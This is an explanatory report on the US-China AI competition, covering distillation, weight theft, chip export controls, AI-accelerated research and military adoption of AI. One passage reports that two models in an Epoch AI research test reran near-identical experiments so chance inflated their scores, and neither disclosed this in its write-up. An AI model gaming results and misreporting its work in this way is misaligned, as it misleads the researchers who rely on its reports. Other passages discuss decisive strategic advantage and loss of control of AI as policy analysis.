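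An open-weight release saves a follower still more work, because the follower can start from a finished model. The follower can study how that model works, train it further for a special purpose, or use it to produce training data for another model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories now release their models with open weights. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In Luong's account, wide use leads to improvements, which attract more use, and this helps Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips.

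American companies keep most of their best models closed, so China no longer depends much on American open-weight releases. Open-weight models now mainly help other countries. A country that could never train a leading model can download one that is perhaps four to seven months behind in hacking ability and pay only to run it, which may cost less than using a closed model. A long attack on one of UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

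Researchers who change jobs take with them the tacit knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Dotterrer cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that between 2019 and 2022 the share of the world's top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese ones rose from 11 to 28 percent. Fewer researchers were also moving between countries. Citing the Stanford survey, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* that the flow of technology experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle.

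China may now gain more from researchers it trains itself than from those returning from America. Almost all of the roughly 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's R1 paper had studied at Chinese universities, and nearly half had studied only there.

### Distillation and theft

Even when American companies keep a model closed, rivals can acquire much of its ability through distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company opens accounts with its competitor, sends the competitor's model a very large number of tasks, and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the model displays. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that an adversary can do this without access to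 the Pentagon's systems, because the Pentagon relies on models from companies that also sell to the public.

Elbaum argues that distillation saves so much data and computing power that limits on chip exports can no longer preserve the American lead. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent $600 to produce a model able to follow instructions, compared with $82,000 for training Meta's Llama. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it further on an OpenAI model's outputs, so its $600 came on top of what Meta had already spent. Distillation is a cheap way to improve an existing model, but training that model in the first place still takes many chips.

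Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but it is unclear how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, though scaling01 is more cautious. Followers also gain ground without distillation, since they can learn what works from a leader's releases.

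The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking when it was strong elsewhere. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests from ordinary customers, which leaves rivals fewer hacking answers to train on. But only three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model did as well as Anthropic's June model on UK AISI's networks, so Moonshot probably had other ways of teaching the skill.

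A rival could avoid training a model by stealing its weights. The thief would have to break into the company's network, copy out a very large file without anyone noticing, and load it onto suitable chips. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Chinese hackers took many times that much data when they stole American stealth designs.

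China needed many years to turn what it knew about stealth into an aircraft, but a stolen model works as soon as the thief can run it. The need for absorptive capacity, which the Gillis describe, therefore gives a model's owner little protection against theft. It better protects the owner's lead in the next model, because a thief without the original team's skills and data will fall behind again.

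In the best-known case of a developer losing control of a model's weights, someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. Within weeks, volunteers had made versions that followed instructions, worked with images or ran on much smaller computers.

### Does computing power still hold followers back?

Dotterrer accepts that ideas are not enough: "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen." But he thinks America's advantage in computing power is less decisive than it looks, because controls on chip exports have been porous and politically short-lived. China also has more than twice America's generating capacity, and data centres use a lot of electricity.

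Later figures suggest that the American advantage in chips is very large. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. It expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. That figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

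The leader is only a few months ahead despite a seven-to-one advantage in computing power. Followers seem able to match a given model with much less computing than the leader used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored 147 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 four months later with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth as many.

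Epoch describes its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. General progress in methods explains only a small part of the difference. Dotterrer writes that each year developers need about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same ability. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall by only about 30 percent over four months.

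Besides matching a rival's model, a country's companies need computing power for the experiments that lead to new methods and for running the finished models. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on the office test and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis. scaling01 notes that in a war, the number of copies of a model each side could run and their speed would matter, and that the rankings leave this out. China could therefore have a model as good as the best American one and still be able to use it far less.

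Dotterrer seems right that discoveries spread too fast for anyone to protect a lead in models for long. His contrast with fissile material is weaker, because although governments cannot control chips as tightly as uranium, only a few companies can make the best chips, and a shortage still limits what rivals can do.

### Export controls on chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies soon found ways around the rules. A smuggler can have a company in a third country order servers, declare that it will use them itself, and then ship them to China. Epoch AI estimates that through 2025, smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip from 2022. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

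Some of this shows up in trade statistics. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

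The controls have made chips scarcer and probably more expensive in China without cutting off the supply. They have not widened the American lead in models, which averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025 and may have shrunk since. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether China would have overtaken the United States without the controls.

In December 2025 the White House loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was not Nvidia's most advanced chip, but Dotterrer notes that 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters of AI chips still relied mainly on that generation. He judged that the decision significantly eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Ten months later, Epoch estimated that China had about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, which does not suggest a dramatic shift. However, the estimate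 counts all chips since 2022, so new sales would change it slowly.

Chinese companies have also rented chips over the internet. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could legally buy restricted chips and let a Chinese company train a model on them without the chips entering China. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced measures to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

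A US interim final rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The Commerce Department cited the risk that traders would divert chips from those countries.

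By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Any effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear, because data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them abroad. If smuggling continues, some of that training will still use American chips.

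### Protecting the models themselves

Chip restrictions don't stop a company from copying a model's answers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee recommended penalties for illicit extraction and more sharing of threat information. It also wants an American open-weight alternative that can compete with the Chinese models, which it found were widely used across the American economy. But such an alternative would also give Chinese companies another model to learn from.

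Companies struggle to stop distillation because someone collecting answers to train a model can look much like a paying customer who uses the product heavily. They can close suspicious accounts or hide a model's reasoning, but hiding the reasoning also makes the product less useful to honest customers. Anthropic had reported several distillation campaigns by July 2026, and UK AISI had not seen the gap in hacking widen by December. The countermeasures may have slowed Chinese companies, but no effect is visible in the published measurements.

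Elbaum proposes giving the armed forces breakthrough AI models before the public gets them. The Pentagon would place liaison officers inside the leading AI companies to learn what the next models can do. If they saw a breakthrough, the Pentagon and the company would agree on a staggered release. During the exclusive period, the military would adapt the model with fresh data from the field and run automated safety checks. Holding back the public release would also delay copying by distillation, which requires access to the model's answers.

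The delay would cost the company sales, and a competitor without such an agreement might release a similar model first. It also wouldn't stop rivals from making their own discoveries. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how long an exclusive period might last. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could fix the flaws it found. About two months later, the company launched Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 puts within a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. A similar arrangement for the Pentagon might add two months to a lead of perhaps four to eight months, and the armed forces would benefit only if they could put the model to use in that time.

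## Could a lead of a few months in AI become decisive?

Four to eight months seems too short a lead to decide a contest between two large states, since a new weapon usually takes years to build. It could be long enough if AI began to speed up AI research. The argument runs in four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to do much of the work of improving AI.
2. The leader reaches that point first, so its research speeds up while its rival's continues at the old pace.
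3. The gap in ability between the two widens.
4. The leader turns its better AI into military superiority before anyone can respond.

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up research at one or more leading companies. The evidence that better AI would lead to military superiority is much weaker.

### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", to a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Bostrom thought that whether anyone could get one depended largely on how fast AI went from about human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete the change before any other had begun it, but if it took decades, several projects could keep pace with one another.

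Few advantages would meet this standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the winner might also have to be safe from every existing or future attack. A state, or an AI acting on its own, could therefore do catastrophic harm without a decisive advantage. The standard also changes over time, since a technology that was enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

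The American atomic monopoly is the closest historical case, and people still disagree about whether it gave the United States a decisive advantage. In the monopoly's first year, the United States had only a handful of bombs, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army to Germany. The Truman administration rejected preventive attacks, so the advantage was never tested in war. A government with a decisive advantage in AI might also decline to use it.

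### How a lead compounds

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. This is realistic, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. If we measure ability in months of progress at the old pace, both sides at first gain one month of ability every month.

The leader's AI then reaches a level at which it doubles the pace of research. Over the next six months, the leader makes twelve months' worth of progress and the follower makes six. The follower then reaches the same level and its pace doubles too, so the gap in ability, which has grown from six months to twelve, stops growing. But the follower still matches each of the leader's achievements six months later, because at double speed it covers twelve months of progress in six.

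In this example, the gap in ability always equals the progress the leader made in the past six months. If the leader worked at ten times the old pace for six months, its lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. A steady lead in months, such as the one UK AISI measured in hacking between July and December 2026, can therefore hide a widening gap in ability. The gap would shrink again if the leader ran out of good ideas and slowed down first.

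The result depends on when the follower gets the speed-up and how much of it. The table shows the position one year after the leader's pace doubles.

| What happens to the follower | Gap in ability, in months of old-pace progress | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Its pace doubles when it reaches the same level | 12 | 6 |
| The speed-up leaks, and its pace doubles after two months | 8 | 4 |
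| Its pace rises by only half when it reaches the same level | 15 | 10 |
| Its pace never rises | 18 | 18 |

If the leader's methods leak early, its lead shrinks below the original six months. A follower that stole the model itself, rather than just the methods, would close the whole gap for a while. If the follower never gets the speed-up, the gap grows by a month every month.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

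Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. The best evidence on progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

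METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement behind the estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than theirs.

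METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the material could speed up other developers, so it was trying to prevent the kind of early leak that shortens a lead.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes a great deal of help. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power still supplies the same amount, better methods must supply three times as much as before to double the total.

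Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays fixed, output grows with the square root of work, so tripling output takes nine times the work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because researchers who move faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

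Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the computing power for experiments probably did not stay fixed. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. Accounting for this increase puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese company that built equally good AI but had fewer chips might get only part of the speed-up. It would then fall further behind, like the follower in the table whose pace rises by only half.

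AI still does badly when it does research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

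OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance raise their scores, and neither explained this properly in its write-up. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still could not fully match its results.

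These results are consistent with METR's. An assistant that cannot carry out a research project may still make researchers much faster by writing their code and running their experiments. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Epoch AI's test covered only one invention, so models might do better or worse on others.

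Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a much bolder forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after reading METR's assessment. They calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

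Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and their biggest source was an assessment whose main evidence they could not see. They also assume that companies will not deliberately slow down. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow down deliberately.

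It is unclear how far the acceleration can go. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* mentions two possible bottlenecks, computing power and the tasks that are hard to automate. Those tasks take up more of the researchers' time as AI takes over the easier work.

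The speed-up may also spread quickly. OpenAI's research staff already get 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every eight hours that people work, so Anthropic is not alone in using AI heavily in this way. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company soon trains an AI that surpasses human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights. An American lead might then shrink just when it was most valuable.

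### From better AI to military power

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes a large enough lead would let one country disempower all the others. The paper proposes examining each possible route to that outcome separately. Some routes are fast, since a government can use a better hacking model as soon as it has one. Others are slow because a new missile, drone or sensor needs materials, factories and real-world tests.

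Armed forces then have to learn to use what they have bought. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects organisation, culture and doctrine to shape how much AI disturbs the balance of power. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, takes the comparison from a paper OpenAI published in February 2026.

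The follower goes through the same stages later. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and both countries take two years to turn a breakthrough in AI into a fielded weapon. The leader would have to win within the six months when it alone has the weapon. Better AI might shorten the two years to one, but if it did so for both countries, the leader would still have only six months. A larger gap in ability would increase the leader's military advantage during those months but wouldn't give it more time.

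The follower may also find a countermeasure sooner than it can build a copy. Germany, for example, needed only about six months to get around Britain's foil strips.

Superiority in conventional weapons would not be decisive against a nuclear power, because the leader would have to stop almost every warhead. If the rival had 300 warheads and the leader destroyed or intercepted 98 percent of them, six would still get through.

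Missile submarines are especially hard to destroy because an attacker has to find them first. In a scenario from OpenAI's paper, as Laird describes it, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, navies could then have detection technology otherwise not expected before the end of the century. The United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class missile submarines in service into the 2080s. A navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, and a rival that noticed could add missiles on land or put its forces on higher alert.

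A leader might instead try to outgrow its rivals economically. The same paper cites a model in which AI that can do most human work doubles the world's productivity in three years, if building that AI takes no more than 2,500 times the computing power of today's largest training runs. Even that doubling would take several times as long as a six-month lead.

Past weapons could be a poor guide, however. If AI produced a century of military science every decade, it might reveal ways to gain power that nobody has considered, and no armed force has experienced such a pace. This would require far more acceleration than METR measured. At double the old pace, a six-month lead equals a year of ordinary progress, and no nuclear-armed state has become helpless by falling a year behind. A lead of a few months looks dangerous mainly if research speeds up many times over and the follower cannot get the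 same speed-up.

### Would rivals let the leader finish?

A rival may attack before it knows whether the leader's advantage will be decisive. According to OpenAI's paper, a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI brings gradual benefits, because a war would harm it more than lagging somewhat. But it may prefer to strike first if it expects AI to give its rival a sudden and permanent advantage.

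Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a theory of deterrence on the fear that a lead in AI could become decisive. They argue that a rival about to build superintelligence threatens a state's survival, because the rival may either lose control of the AI or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect great powers to disable any project that comes close. A state might hack a training run to corrupt it or, in the extreme, bomb data centres.

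*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If it works, a lead never has time to compound, because the leader either holds back or loses its project to sabotage. The paper also argues that an American crash programme could cause a crisis even if it produced no superweapon. In one scenario, the United States outpaces China and keeps control of its AI. The balance of power barely changes, but Beijing treats the attempt to gain a monopoly as a severe escalation.

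Deterrence of this kind requires limits that both sides can monitor, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Outsiders cannot easily see research speeding up inside a company. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public learned of this judgement almost four months later, though spies might have learned sooner.

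Governments would also have to agree on where the limit lies. A very large training run has a beginning and an end and might be a relatively easy target for sabotage, but a gradual speedup in research has no clear point at which it crosses a limit. Even with access to Anthropic's data, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace of research plausible, so two hostile governments could easily disagree about whether one of them had crossed the limit.

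The threat of sabotage must also be credible. Governments may be too slow to develop the means to carry it out, and may have to repeat the sabotage as the target recovers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that most past sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying a data centre would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. Companies would also need security good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to get in.

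*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence but expects it to be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making advanced AI easier to build. The paper accepts that threats of sabotage could lead to war, but argues that an unrestrained race could too, and that deterrence would at least give researchers more time to solve technical problems.

A rival could also steal the leader's technology. Spies with enough access to corrupt a training run could probably copy the model or its methods, and a government might well prefer catching up in secret to starting a conflict over a data centre.

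## Does having better AI models give a country a stronger military?

Better AI models strengthen a country's military only after it learns to use them, and a rival with slightly worse models may learn sooner. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used leading models to process targets many times faster than before, but the bombing brought little strategic success. China's military is trying out AI in every domain of warfare, though there is little public evidence that AI helps it find and strike targets faster.

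### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a military can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

Who gains from a military innovation depends on whether it mainly requires expensive equipment or reorganisation. Horowitz explained in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010) that innovations built around expensive new equipment favour countries that are already powerful. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation can harm those countries, because the routines that made them good at the old way of fighting hold them back. His example was blitzkrieg, the fast, coordinated attacks with which Germany defeated France in 1940. France had plenty of tanks but had not organised its army to use them this way.

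He also tested the theory on armed groups' adoption of suicide bombing. Younger groups adopted it more readily than older ones, which had settled methods and members who could block change. Critics argued in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF that a group's size is a better guide to its flexibility than its age. If scholars cannot agree on how to measure flexibility, they will struggle to predict which armies will adopt AI quickly.

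A military may find it harder to reorganise around AI than to pay for it, because it can start from an open-weight model. It then has to prepare its own data, connect the model to its equipment, write new procedures and persuade officers to trust the results. Horowitz warned in 2010 that America's expertise with carriers, fighters and bombers might make it harder for the country to shift to uncrewed aircraft and cyberwarfare, though he was optimistic that it could adapt.

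### Spreading a technology and inventing it

In a related argument about whole economies, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) writes in *The Innovation Fallacy* that which country introduces a technology matters less than which countries use it widely. Before the First World War, the United States did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. But in 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as Britain's or Germany's, and it overtook Britain in productivity.

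In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use the history of electricity to examine how AI could affect armed forces. They call both general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and work best when other things change along with them. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial dynamos.

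Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military depends on its country's civilian industry for a technology like electricity. Before 1914 the Russian military paid for electrical research and trained scientists, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans overheard their marching orders and went on to capture 100,000 men. Yet Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a smaller group of specialists. This makes it less likely that general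 poverty or a backward officer corps fully explains Russia's failure with electricity.

Horowitz thinks commercial AI may spread quickly between militaries. Ding and Dafoe object that buying a single dynamo did not electrify an army. Both may be right, since a model can spread in months while armies take years to learn to use it.

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI. He counts 159 American universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China, but the data are from 2020 and 2021. In his US Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) said that his argument mainly concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power. He also said China's language models were years behind, but within about two years the gap had shrunk to months.

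Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, armed forces might not feel its largest effects until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that AI may differ from electricity. Armies have already found narrower uses for AI.

### From a model lead to a fielded lead

A simple formula connects a lead in models to a lead in what forces can do:

fielded lead = model lead + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

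In the earlier example, the model lead is 7 months, but the follower has the capability 5 months before the leader (7 + 12 − 24 = −5). The table keeps that model lead and changes the adoption times. All the figures are invented.

| Leader's adoption time (months) | Follower's adoption time (months) | Leader's fielded lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | −5 |
| 19 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 12 | 24 | 19 |

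Cutting a month from the time a military takes to adopt AI models helps as much as adding a month to its country's lead in models. It may also be easier, because rivals keep catching up in models whatever the leader does.

Adoption time varies widely by use. A military that already has a suitable computer system can install a new model quickly, which is why a Pentagon rule calls for its forces to have new models within 30 days. A new drone takes longer because it also needs factories, spare parts and trained crews.

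The formula also assumes that the capability requires the leader's best model, but many military uses don't. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. The think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Both sides can build such software without a frontier model, so a lead in frontier models gives little advantage there.

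### What slows the American military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in August 2026, examines why the U.S. military takes so long to adopt AI. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. The study focuses on autonomous drones, which can navigate and carry out missions without a human controlling them. It sorts the barriers into eight groups and considers which of them a major war would lower.

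| Barrier | Example | What Steckler expects in a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an unsuitable drone until 2025 | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
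| Bureaucracy | A programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but the same shortages |
| Testing | The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but could not begin operations until 2019 | Faster tests, with some minimum standard |
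| Integration into units | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Still difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Somewhat faster, but people still decide |

The helicopter programme began in Iraq in 2006, when an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. A brigade commander said that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when each worked alone. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairing routine with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. But the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in winds that an Apache could handle, and the helicopter crews were too busy to manage it.

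Some units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. But the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing, and kept publishing papers praising the pairing after announcing that it would end. Steckler concludes that the military tends to resist a new method but, once it adopts one, to keep using it even when it is failing.

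The Pentagon's leaders supported Replicator, the drone programme in the table, but most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The Pentagon had paid for Replicator from the existing budgets of the Army, Navy and other services to avoid creating new bureaucracy, and the services then insisted on using their existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition.

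American forces can also field new weapons quickly. In the summer of 2025, a small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract to build LUCAS, an attack drone that it reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Its simple, proven design probably helped. It is unclear how many the company could make.

Steckler expects a war for survival against China to lower most of the barriers, but perhaps too late. Ukraine's leaders also doubted small, cheap drones at first, but the fighting changed their minds. A war would not quickly produce factories, trained units, or parts that only China makes. In the Second World War, the United States had two years to prepare before it joined the fighting, but still lost more B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to the enemy.

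Steckler acknowledges that autonomous drones are among the hardest cases. Software for planning or intelligence needs no new factories and is cheaper for the military to test. But the military can be slow to make even changes that require no manufacturing. For example, the Army took twelve years to replace a fitness test.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon hopes to overcome some of these barriers by reorganising. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a goal of starting operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.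 Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

A single headquarters could avoid the divided responsibility that hampered Replicator. But Steckler points out that one office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, and the programme has still been delayed by more than a decade and its costs have grown by $250 billion. Even if the new command stays on schedule, it will take a year to set up, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI models.

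The team planning the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The clearest American success in adopting AI is in choosing targets. The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, has been in development since 2017. It relies mainly on computer vision, which recognises objects in images, but Palantir recently added frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude.

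Steckler cites figures from an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The military processed fewer than 100 targets a day before it used computer vision, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 after it added Claude.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven's users could have processed that many targets in less than three days. Processing speed therefore probably no longer limited the campaign. The supply of aircraft and bombs, the time commanders took to approve strikes, or a shortage of worthwhile targets may have mattered more.

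It is also unclear how much of the gain depended on having the best model. The first increase, at least tenfold, came from computer vision, which is older and more widely available. Claude brought a further fivefold increase, but an open-weight model a few months behind might have provided much of that.

Steckler writes that the bombing of Iran has struggled to produce favourable results. He compares it with Vietnam, where American forces flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and the number flown was a notoriously poor measure of success. Faster targeting lets a military destroy more of its chosen targets, but its leaders still have to judge whether the losses will make the enemy give in. The military also still needs defences at home and at bases abroad, and the Pentagon had to ask Ukraine for help against Iranian drones.

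The war may also have come too early to test what a military reorganised around AI could do. Steckler argues that Maven has not fundamentally changed how America fights. In this respect the Pentagon resembles the factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else in the factory.

### What China's military is buying

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its plan to use AI "intelligentization". The PLA first acquired modern weapons and then connected them through networks. It now wants to use AI to analyze the data those weapons produce and to automate some of what they do. Xi Jinping has set the goal of a world-class military by mid-century.

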